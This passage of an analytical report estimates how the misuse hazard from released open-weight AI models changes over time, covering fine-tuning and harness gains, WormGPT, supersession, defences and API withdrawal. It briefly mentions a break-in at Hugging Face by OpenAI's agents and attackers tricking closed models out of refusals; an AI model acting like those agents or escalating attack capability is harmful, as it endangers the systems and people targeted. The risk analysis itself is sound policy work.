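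Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The one-off computation needed was typically under 1% of that used in the original training. The table gives some of their estimates, which are now dated because they describe models from 2023 and earlier.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training computation | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
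|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained judge | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Training it on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Training it on its own automatically checked solutions | over 22 | about 0.04% | 1 |

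Each figure comes from tasks where the technique did well. A calculator, for example, improves arithmetic but not translation. A large gain can also mean that extra training computation barely helps on a particular test. Davidson and colleagues' trend line gave one combination of techniques a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, and they concluded that the line was probably wrong. They also doubted that the gains from combined techniques multiply.

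For a risk budget, the costs of these techniques matter at least as much as the gains, because far more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. One percent of that would be $500,000, but some of the techniques cost less than 0.01%, which would be $5,000.

### Better fine-tuning

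New methods and data let people train the same weights to a higher level, which raises Δp. Moonshot's work on Kimi K3 showed how far a well-funded developer can take one base model. Outsiders also modify models often, mostly for harmless purposes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads on Hugging Face went to fine-tuned models and 16% to models trained further on general data. About 7% went to models that had been modified two or more times.

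Open-weight models can learn from stronger models, which makes the risk of old weights harder to forecast. The best model in the world has no stronger model to learn from, but an open-weight model nearly always does, because the best closed models are ahead of it and keep improving after its release. Researchers disagree about how much the weaker model learns. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) noted in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that some researchers found large improvements, while others thought the weaker model mostly picked up the stronger model's style and remained about as inaccurate as before.

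Fine-tuning also takes skill, which AI may start to supply. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to improve other models by training them. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, and agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, released about six months later, scored 23.2%. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models being trained scored 51.1%. In early 2026, then, the agents scored less than half as high as human experts. If later agents close the gap, attackers will no longer need to know how to train a model, which would raise both N and Δp.

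### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding, or a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It raises Δp by turning a model that answers questions into a system that can carry out a long task. People can also keep improving it indefinitely without changing the weights.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, studied how much a stronger model can help a weaker one by writing a software harness for it. The stronger model received 5% of the questions from four benchmarks about what people in a story believe or want, and could use them to test and revise its harness any number of times. When the finished harnesses were tested on 3,900 questions, the best one raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 0.49 to 0.91.

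Better builders wrote better harnesses, and a weaker model gained more from them than a stronger one did. Both findings suggest that old weights can benefit from progress elsewhere. But most of the improvement came from ordinary code that took over parts of the reasoning. On one benchmark, the builders found that a set of rules was enough to produce the answers. If an attacker's software handles most of the task, almost any model would be adequate, and it makes little sense to attribute the result to one release.

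The largest recent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. The table shows its scores in both harnesses at every reasoning setting.

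| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, preserved reasoning | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

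The two headline scores come from different settings, and the gap is larger when the setting is the same. On "low", changing the harness raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0% and nearly halved the cost. An attacker who finds a better harness may therefore get better results from a model for less money.

Astra's result shows how much a test with a plain harness can understate what a model can do. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls its memory completely and could build something similar to Astra's setup. The result is not evidence of harm, because Astra is a closed model and the benchmark consists of games with fixed rules. It also doesn't show growth over time, because ARC Prize reported both scores together.

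In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a smaller effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. A software vendor's claim is closer to the situation of old weights. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the vendor's harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, another closed model, from 30.16% to 99.95% after the model's release. The figure is the company's own and comes from a page promoting its product.

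Fine-tuning does not seem to fully replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to imitate a scaffolded system without the scaffold. Models of the same size performed worse than the original system, although larger models, longer reasoning or a simpler scaffold could close the gap. A developer that fine-tunes a model for dangerous tasks before release, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models, would therefore miss part of the risk if it tested the fine-tuned model without good scaffolding.

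A score of 99.9% leaves no room to measure further improvement, so ARC-AGI-3 cannot show where the gains from harnesses level off. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the remaining errors were concentrated in the hardest questions, such as those about what one person thinks another believes about a third.

### More computation per task

A user can also let a model work for longer, or try the same task many times and keep the successful attempt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these and similar methods would help an attacker with a small compute budget. The study gave a simulated attacker an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and 8 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one data-centre chip for a working day. The attacker could repeat attempts, allow longer ones, rewrite the instructions, retrain the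 model on its own successes or reorganise the scaffolding.

With that budget, performance on a set of hacking puzzles rose to more than 40% above its starting level. The final test had only 36 puzzles, taken from a competition for secondary-school students. Wei and colleagues did not let the attacker use outside sources or stronger models, because they wanted to be sure that the gains came from the model itself. A real attacker could use such help but would face harder targets.

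The gains from repeated attempts shrink quickly. Wei and colleagues cite a rule of thumb in which the chance of at least one success in k attempts is roughly e^(−c/k^d), where c and d are positive numbers that depend on the model and the task. With c = 1 and d = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, one attempt succeeds 37% of the time. The chance rises to 61% with four attempts, 78% with 16 and 88% with 64, so each fourfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

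Repetition also helps only someone who can start again and can tell when they have succeeded. An attacker studying a copy of a program on their own computer can do both, but someone guessing passwords on a live website will get locked out after a few tries. In biological work, there is usually no instant way to check for success, and failed attempts take weeks and use up materials. More computation should therefore raise Δp more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, so a developer should not use one growth rate for both. It may also raise the attempt rate in cyberattacks, because one person can run many attempts at once.

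### Cheaper access

When fine-tuning and running a model become cheaper, more people can do it, which raises N. The savings were already large by 2023. Chan and colleagues describe a method that adjusts only a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. For GPT-3, it reduced the number of parameters to train by a factor of about 10,000, apparently with no loss of performance. Combining it with compression, which stores each parameter less precisely, cut the memory needed for fine-tuning to one-fifteenth. They also describe how groups can share the cost by spreading training over many ordinary computers or merging models that different people have trained.

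Chan and colleagues argue that lower costs raise the number of attacks even if nobody's motives change. Some people would attack if it were easy enough, and each reduction in cost makes an attack seem worthwhile to a few more of them. This raises a in the hazard formula. Cheaper fine-tuning also helps the authorities who try to catch attackers, but Chan and colleagues expect the attackers to gain more. Their argument is not based on measurements, and they concede that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for the chemical attacks they use as an example.

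Open-weight models are already very widely used. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. Automated systems download the same file many times, so there are fewer users than downloads, but the count leaves little doubt that people who want a model can get one. Most altered models are small. 10a Labs found that 41% had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and one of the copies that Tech Against Terrorism tested could run on a phone.

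The strongest open-weight models are much larger than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is hundreds of times the size. Attackers can rent the machines to run it, but renting costs money and leaves records with the cloud provider. Its N could therefore keep growing for years as hardware and compression improve. The N of a small model may be near its limit on release day, because N can't exceed the number of people who have the other means to attempt an attack. Righetti's estimates for bioterrorism showed that this number depends on how much expertise a model can replace, so a gain in capability can also raise the limit.

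### Misuse years after release

WormGPT, a chatbot that a young programmer sold to criminals in 2023, is the case of late misuse with the clearest dates. Cybersixgill's *New WormGPT crimeware generates malicious code and phishing lures* reports that the person advertising it on a Russian-language forum named GPT-J-6B as the underlying model. Infosecurity Europe's *The Dark Side of Generative AI* reports that the research group EleutherAI created GPT-J-6B in 2021 and that the security firm SlashNext analysed WormGPT in July 2023. The misuse came about two years after the model was created.

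SlashNext said that criminals had used WormGPT extensively to defraud businesses by email. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that customers were trying to make ransomware and phishing scams with it, and that its maker had begun to restrict what they could do. This misuse was far from catastrophic, but a risk assessment that covered only GPT-J's first year would have missed it.

Better techniques probably explain only part of the delay. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and Cybersixgill describes WormGPT as a knockoff of it. Criminals seem to have started wanting such tools after they saw what a chatbot could do for them. Nobody could have found this rise in the attempt rate by testing GPT-J in 2021.

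Modified image models have done more harm. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People keep producing these images with many different models, so there is no single delay to compare with WormGPT's two years.

Evidence of terrorist use is limited. Tech Against Terrorism found one case, in which a self-described Nazi took a model without safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access to it for $14.88. It found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested.

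*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. This is some evidence that the hazard from open weights has been low, but it is weaker than it looks. Much of the documentation comes from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see what their customers do, and nobody has comparable records for models run on private computers.

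### Do old weights have a ceiling?

One objection to forecasting a rising hazard is that old models fail at hard tasks because they are not intelligent enough, which better software or prompting cannot fix. On this view, people find most of the easy improvements soon after release, and the hazard then levels off even if the weights stay in use. If better elicitation could do as much as the rising forecast assumes, people should be able to make the best model of 18 months ago perform like today's best.

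Several of the findings above fit this view. Repeated attempts bring diminishing returns, the best harnesses still failed on the hardest questions, and a model of the same size could not fully absorb what a scaffold added. In *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contributors argue instead that current models can do much that people have not yet drawn out of them, especially on messy real-world tasks where success is hard to check. They conclude that open-weight models are "more dangerous than they seem".

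Part of the disagreement is about what later training does. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* presents the theory that it mostly draws out abilities the model already has. The main counterargument is that it teaches specific skills, and in one experiment a model was still improving after 14 million training examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training can both make a model more likely to do what it already could and expand what it is able to do. If attackers can only draw out existing abilities, the original weights limit what they can get from the model, but if they can add new ones, the limit depends on their data, their teacher models and the size of the model.

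Researchers could test whether fine-tuning drew out an existing ability or created a new one by giving the original model a very large number of attempts at each task. If the original model succeeds once in a thousand tries and the fine-tuned version succeeds half the time, the ability was there from the start. If the original never succeeds in a million tries and the fine-tuned version succeeds regularly, the training probably created a new ability.

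The most direct evidence would come from testing the same old weights every year with the best methods then available. The tests would need to cover dangerous tasks and be hard enough that no score reaches 100%. Each year, the testers should also run a much weaker model in the same harness. If it does just as well, the danger comes from the harness and the old weights add little. If the old weights' scores flatten over several years while harnesses and teacher models keep improving, that would be good evidence of a ceiling on what those weights can do.

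Davidson and colleagues named this as an open question in 2023, and the answer could greatly change a lifetime charge. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and rises 30% a year, but stops at three times its starting value, it would reach that ceiling in the sixth year. The ten-year cumulative hazard would then be 0.024, compared with 0.043 without a ceiling. A ceiling at ten times the starting value would make almost no difference, because the hazard would not reach it until the tenth year.

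## What lowers the risk after release

A ceiling on what people can get out of old weights would stop the hazard from rising but would not lower it. A release's lifetime charge could be lower if attackers switch to another model, if defenders close off the kinds of harm the model makes easier, or if the release itself prevents some catastrophes. Each could justify charging less than the 4.2% calculated for the rising path in the ten-year example, and a developer has an obvious interest in claiming all three.

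### When attackers switch models

Supersession occurs when attackers replace a model with a more capable or cheaper one. It moves risk from one release to another without making the world safer, because the attacks continue with the new model.

On the rising path, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 30% a year, so the cumulative hazard over ten years is 0.0426. Suppose a stronger open-weight model comes out after six months and every attacker switches to it. The old model then adds only half a year of hazard at 0.1% a year, or 0.0005, so its charge falls from 4.2% to 0.05%.

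If only 80% of the misuse moves, the old model keeps a fifth of its hazard for the other nine and a half years:

H = 0.0005 + 0.2 × (0.0426 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0089

The charge is then about 0.9%, almost 18 times what it would be if everyone switched. The table shows the ten-year charge for other shares, and for a switch after two years instead of six months.

| Share of misuse that moves | Charge if it moves after six months | Charge if it moves after two years |
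|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% | 0.23% |
| 95% | 0.26% | 0.43% |
| 80% | 0.89% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| None | 4.2% | 4.2% |

When people switch to a newer model matters much less than how many keep using the old one, unless nearly everyone switches. The example assumes that the remaining misuse keeps growing by 30% a year, so if a fifth of the hazard remains, it reaches 0.21% a year by year ten, twice the model's total hazard on release day. That growth assumption may be too pessimistic, since people might stop building tools for an outdated model.

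Some attackers would keep using an older model, for several reasons. The strongest open-weight models need rented data-centre machines, so they can't replace a model that runs on a laptop. An attacker whose software already works with an old model may have no reason to change it. Some attackers would presumably also accept a weaker model because it is much cheaper. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a long simulated cyberattack cost an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

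### How soon a stronger model arrives

Recent open-weight models have not stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 that July, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 scored 148.2 and 151.6 in January and April 2026. Each of these models was outscored by another open model within a little over four months, although the scores are uncertain by several points and the smallest increase may not be real.

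However, a general index cannot establish which model an attacker would choose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, five points below Qwen3-235B, which had come out eleven days earlier. But in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology, and it matched or outscored other open-weight models on their tests. They had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so the comparison favours gpt-oss. Still, a developer should look for successors separately in biology and in cyberattacks.

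A better closed model is less likely to replace an open model than a better open one is, because its provider can filter requests and ban users. But the lag between closed and open models helps to predict when an open model of a given ability will appear. Epoch AI estimated this lag in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the last date on which no existing model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher score. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

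An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. The true gap may be larger than these figures because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the lag for cyberattacks alone and puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

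Closed models then improved sharply in April 2026, and AISI warned that its figures cannot be used to predict whether open models will improve as sharply. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

All this makes six months a reasonable guess for when a stronger open-weight model will arrive, but it provides no evidence about how many attackers will switch to that model.

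### How long old models stay in use

Downloads are the most obvious evidence of how quickly users switch models. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) compared the site's 1,000 most popular models at several dates and found that about half had dropped off the list by the next date. The equivalent list for NPM, a library of JavaScript software, was much more stable. The turnover on Hugging Face may overstate how quickly users move on, because many of the models later returned to the list, and a model can drop off while its use is still growing if others grow faster.

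It is hard to work out a rate of decline from rankings because Hugging Face publishes only each model's total downloads. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) recorded these totals every day from September 2024 to see how they changed, and counted the fine-tuned versions that people uploaded in each month after a model's release. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's own weekly records back to June 2020. The data for a decline curve therefore exist, but there seems to be no established figure for how long it takes the use of an open-weight model to halve.

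A risk budget based on downloads over time could be wrong even if the download data are good. Someone who downloads a file once can use it for years without appearing in the data again. Copies made for personal computers are also easy to miss, and *The ATOM Report* leaves them out when it counts the modified versions of each model. Attackers may not behave like ordinary users, who have good reasons to want the newest model. For example, the criminals behind WormGPT were selling access to a model that was two years old.

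A developer therefore has little basis for assuming that all misuse will move. Until someone measures how attackers switch, it would be more honest to give a range, such as the table's 0.26% if 95% of misuse moves to 2.1% if 50% does.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Supersession reduces the risk attributed to an old model. A similar argument can reduce the risk attributed to a new one, because some of the misuse would have happened with older models anyway. The new model's absolute risk is all the risk associated with it, whatever else is available, and its marginal risk is what remains after subtracting the risk from misuse that would have happened anyway.

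Marginal risk has been the usual standard for judging openness, and *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus in its favour. The standard is appealing because a model that merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible adds minimal risk, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, and blocking its release would achieve very little.

Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but raised an objection to their own work. They warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of danger without a clear jump from any one release, so they recommended considering absolute risk as well.

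The baseline, meaning the risk from models already available, rises with each release. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models, and the next developer can add gpt-oss to that list. They also included a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker could already get by tricking a closed model. That comparison is fair on release day, but a provider can later fix or withdraw a closed model, so a developer who subtracts its risk from a ten-year estimate is assuming the provider will do neither in that time.

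The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. Under a rule based only on distance from the frontier, models can become steadily more dangerous without ever facing stricter tests if they stay well below the frontier as it advances. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 might have qualified for the lighter measures because it was almost 8 index points behind OpenAI's best model, but it scored higher than GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of the previous August.

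Deducting for both supersession and existing risk can leave most of the hazard uncounted. In an invented example, the old model follows the rising path until, after six months, a new open-weight model takes over all the misuse and makes the hazard 10% higher than it would have been. Over the old model's ten years, the two models together add 0.0005 + 1.1 × 0.0421 = 0.0468.

The old model's developer says that attackers have moved on, and accepts a charge of 0.0005. The new model's developer says that most of the misuse would have happened anyway, and accepts only the extra tenth, 0.0042. The charges add up to 0.0047, a tenth of the actual hazard. Yet each developer is right about the effect of its own decision, because if it alone had held back, the hazard would have fallen by only the amount it accepted. Removing the rest would have required both to hold back.

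A shared budget can allow one of the deductions, but not both. The table gives the cumulative hazard charged under each rule.

| Rule | Old model | New model | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow both deductions | 0.0005 | 0.0042 | 0.0047 |
| Charge each model for the misuse that people carry out with it | 0.0005 | 0.0463 | 0.0468 |
| Charge each model for what it adds to earlier releases | 0.0426 | 0.0042 | 0.0468 |

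Counting all misuse of a model against its developer's share of the risk budget requires a forecast of when attackers will switch to another model. Counting only the risk that each model adds to that of earlier releases avoids this forecast, but assigns almost all of the risk to the earliest developer. Either rule gives the correct total if every developer sharing the budget follows it.

Absolute accounting has problems too. It can count the same risk more than once. Suppose ten developers each release an equally capable model, and attackers would be equally satisfied with any of them. If the hazard from all ten together is 0.1% a year, assigning the full 0.1% to each developer gives a total of 1.0%, ten times too much. It also seems unfair to assign a developer risk that would be almost unchanged if it withheld its model.

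Hedlin argues that the United States should fund safer open-weight models of its own. If it abandoned open-weight models, he argues, Chinese ones would continue to spread, and some of these might be more dangerous than American alternatives.

This argument is strong when a developer or a country has to act alone, but all ten developers in the example could make it at once. A regulator with authority over all of them could prevent the whole 0.1%, so it has to record the whole 0.1% in its budget. It could do this by counting 0.01% against each developer. Anyone claiming that a risk would exist anyway also has to say when it would have arisen. If a rival would have published an equivalent model six months later, the first developer is still responsible for the risk during those six months.

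Evidence for such claims is limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and calls for more research.

### Better defences

When a newer model supersedes a released one, the hazard only moves to the newer model, but better defences can reduce the hazard from all models. How fast they reduce it depends on the kind of attack.

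Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. Once someone reports a flaw, the manufacturer can issue a patch, which protects every computer that installs it from attacks on that flaw, whichever model the attacker uses. This reduces Δp in the hazard formula. Defenders can also use newer models to find the flaws that an old model could exploit. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

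Four to seven months is not long, though, and some organisations take years to update their systems. New software also brings new flaws, some of which an old model will be able to find. The cyber hazard from one set of weights should still fall eventually, but it could be serious for the first year or two.

Biological knowledge is harder to defend against, because nobody can issue a fix for people's vulnerability to a virus. In a reply, published by Anthropic, to the industry's July letter on open weights, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Greenblatt adds that the risk could grow as researchers design more dangerous viruses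 and the designs become public.

The more promising defences make it harder to turn the knowledge into a weapon. Companies that make DNA to order could screen every order and verify their customers. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from later models that can substantially help with advanced bioweapons research. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, lists fertiliser sellers, synthetic biology companies and cybersecurity firms among those who can reduce the risk after a model is public. It also claims that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that claim is about the models of August 2025.

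To lower the risk, defences have to outpace improvements in what people can do with the weights. If those improvements raise the hazard by 30% a year, defences must cut it by 23% a year just to keep it level, since 1.3 × 0.77 is about 1. To halve it every two years, they must cut it by 46% a year. Regular software updates might achieve that for some cyberattacks. In biology, the hazard is more likely to fall in occasional large steps, such as after a new law on DNA screening.

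Suppose such a law removes two thirds of the hazard on the rising path. The ten-year charge falls from 4.2% to 1.7% if the law takes effect after three years, and to 2.2% if it takes effect after six. But a developer cannot assume the law will pass. If it is equally likely to take effect after three years or never, the expected cumulative hazard is 0.030, compared with 0.017 if it were certain to take effect after three years. Anyone who claims the reduction should name the measure, the date and the probability, so that others can later check whether the measure took effect.

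Governments may also respond to an early attack. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander argues that societies hate preparing for threats but react strongly once someone gets hurt. He expects hacking with open models to provoke a ban long before it could bring down the internet. He worries more about bioterrorism, but notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the first few deaths will set off a panic.

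Alexander acknowledges the main weakness in this argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no one may attempt a small attack before large ones become possible. Another problem for a lifetime charge is that a ban would stop new releases and might make old models harder to find, but would not erase the copies people already have. An early attack would reduce the hazard from an existing model only if it also led to better defences or deterred attackers.

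### The July 2026 letter and the case for benefits

The industry letter against prohibiting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July 2026. Its list of signatories had grown to 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, which signed late (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but give economic and safety reasons for allowing them. They say open models create competition, let small companies and universities build on advanced AI, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that open models help defenders, that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in models they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. They do not try to quantify any of this.

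Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents had provided an example the week before. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but commercial models blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

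The case shows that open models can help defenders when closed ones refuse, but not how much credit a release should get for that. The model helped investigate an intrusion that had already happened, and there is no sign that it prevented a catastrophe. Another open-weight model might also have worked. Hugging Face said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers. If those providers gave verified security teams less restricted access, open weights would have less of an advantage.

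Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants developers to test models for dangers before release. Both sides have commercial interests, since many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

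Greenblatt's argument for openness is about a different danger, the loss of human control over AI. With open weights, outside safety researchers can retrain the models, study versions without refusals and examine their internal workings. Open models could also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from bioterrorism, but attaches several conditions to that view.

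If AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, the benefit would be much smaller. If governments and companies were likely to handle future risks well, he doubts the deaths would be worth accepting. Open models could also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably harmful. He expects open releases to become harmful on balance once models can copy themselves and operate without human help, or can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast.

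### Do benefits belong in the budget?

A benefit can reduce the charge if it lowers the same hazard that the budget measures. If a model helps security teams prevent large cyberattacks, its cyber hazard is the attacks it enables minus the attacks it prevents. A developer that subtracts the misuse that would have happened with other models must also subtract the protection those models would have provided. In Hugging Face's case, that might leave very little credit for GLM-5.2.

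Economic benefits, however, are better weighed when choosing the limit than subtracted from risk in the ledger. Suppose one model adds no risk and brings no benefit, while another adds a 4% chance of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and brings benefits that its developer considers equally large. If benefits cancelled risk, both models would have a charge of zero, and readers of the ledger could not tell that one of them was dangerous. A society that values open models highly could instead allow a 2% risk over ten years rather than 1%, and the ledger would still show how much of that limit had been used.

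Greenblatt roughly estimates the expected harm from models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that harm, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model only through closed access. He doubts that the benefits other than reduced risk are that large. The AI Frontiers commentary also calls for weighing risks against benefits, but it would restrict open models only on strong evidence of harm. Some benefits have no obvious price. For example, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the possibility that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

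The reduction in loss-of-control risk is the hardest case, because the benefit is itself measured in catastrophic risk. A budget that covers all AI catastrophes could in principle include it. But if the risk is as large as Greenblatt's 30%, a modest claimed improvement can cancel almost any charge. Reducing it to 25% would more than offset the entire ten-year charge on the rising path. Every developer could claim that publishing its model had achieved this, and no existing method could show whether it had.

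The benefit may also fade sooner than the harm. Safety researchers usually want to study recent models, so they will stop studying an old release, but someone planning an attack can keep using it as long as it is good enough. A developer who claims ten years of research benefits should have to show that people would still be doing useful research on the model in year ten.

For these reasons, a budget should credit a release only for measured reductions in the same threat. Whoever sets the limit can consider any other benefits, but the developer should not be the one to set it. Greenblatt thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms, but he still says that a company publishing such a model on its own authority would be acting unilaterally and aggressively. He would leave the decision to an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly.

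## What the ability to withdraw an API model is worth

Better defences and newer rival models can lower the hazard from any release, but the developer of an open-weight model has to wait for them. An API provider can act sooner by changing the model or switching it off. This withdrawal option lowers the charge more when the provider uses it quickly and reliably.

### From warning to withdrawal

The provider first has to notice a problem, for example by finding misuse in its logs, learning of a new way around the safeguards, or running a test in which better scaffolding gives the model a new capability. Someone then has to decide whether the problem is serious enough to act on. The mildest response is to patch the model or its filters. The provider can also restrict a risky feature to verified customers, ban particular users, or withdraw the model altogether.

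Risk keeps accumulating until the action takes effect, and some may remain afterwards. A simple formula for the charge is:

H(API) = H(before) + (1 − q × e) × H(after)

H(before) is the cumulative hazard up to the moment the provider's action takes effect. H(after) is the hazard that would build up from then until the end of the accounting horizon if nobody acted. The probability that the provider acts is q, and e is the share of the later hazard that its action removes. For published weights, q × e is close to zero, so the charge is nearly the whole lifetime hazard.

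Suppose a model follows the rising path from the ten-year example, in which the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 30% a year. The provider plans to withdraw the model if the hazard passes 0.2% a year. That happens at the start of the fourth year, when it reaches 0.22%, and the provider takes six months to notice, decide and shut the model down. The cumulative hazard is then:

0.0010 + 0.0013 + 0.0017 + ½ × 0.0022 ≈ 0.0051

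The option to withdraw the model reduces the charge from 4.2% to about 0.5%, a cut of almost nine tenths. In this example, the API model starts with the same hazard as an open-weight one, to isolate the effect of withdrawal. In practice, the provider's filters would probably stop some misuse from the first day, which would lower the charge further.

The table shows what happens if the provider acts sooner or later.

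| When the provider withdraws the model | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year 4 | 0.0040 | 0.40% |
| Midway through year 4 | 0.0051 | 0.51% |
| Midway through year 5 | 0.0076 | 0.76% |
| Midway through year 6 | 0.0109 | 1.1% |
| Midway through year 8 | 0.0207 | 2.1% |
| Never | 0.0426 | 4.2% |

A provider that acts four years late still halves the charge, because so much of the hazard on this path comes at the end. A 10% chance that the provider never acts during the ten years raises the expected cumulative hazard from 0.0051 to 0.0088, which is more than a one-year delay would add. A 50% chance raises it to 0.024.

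A patch that removes 90% of the hazard also gives 0.0088, since q and e have the same effect in the formula. But the remaining tenth keeps growing, and by the tenth year it is about 0.1% a year, the same as the hazard on release day. The provider would therefore have to keep patching.

The six months in the example may be optimistic, because nobody can measure the hazard directly. At a hazard of 0.2% a year, a catastrophe probably won't happen for centuries, and there may be few serious attempts to learn from. The provider would have to infer the hazard from test results and from the misuse attempts its filters catch.

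### Quasi-option value

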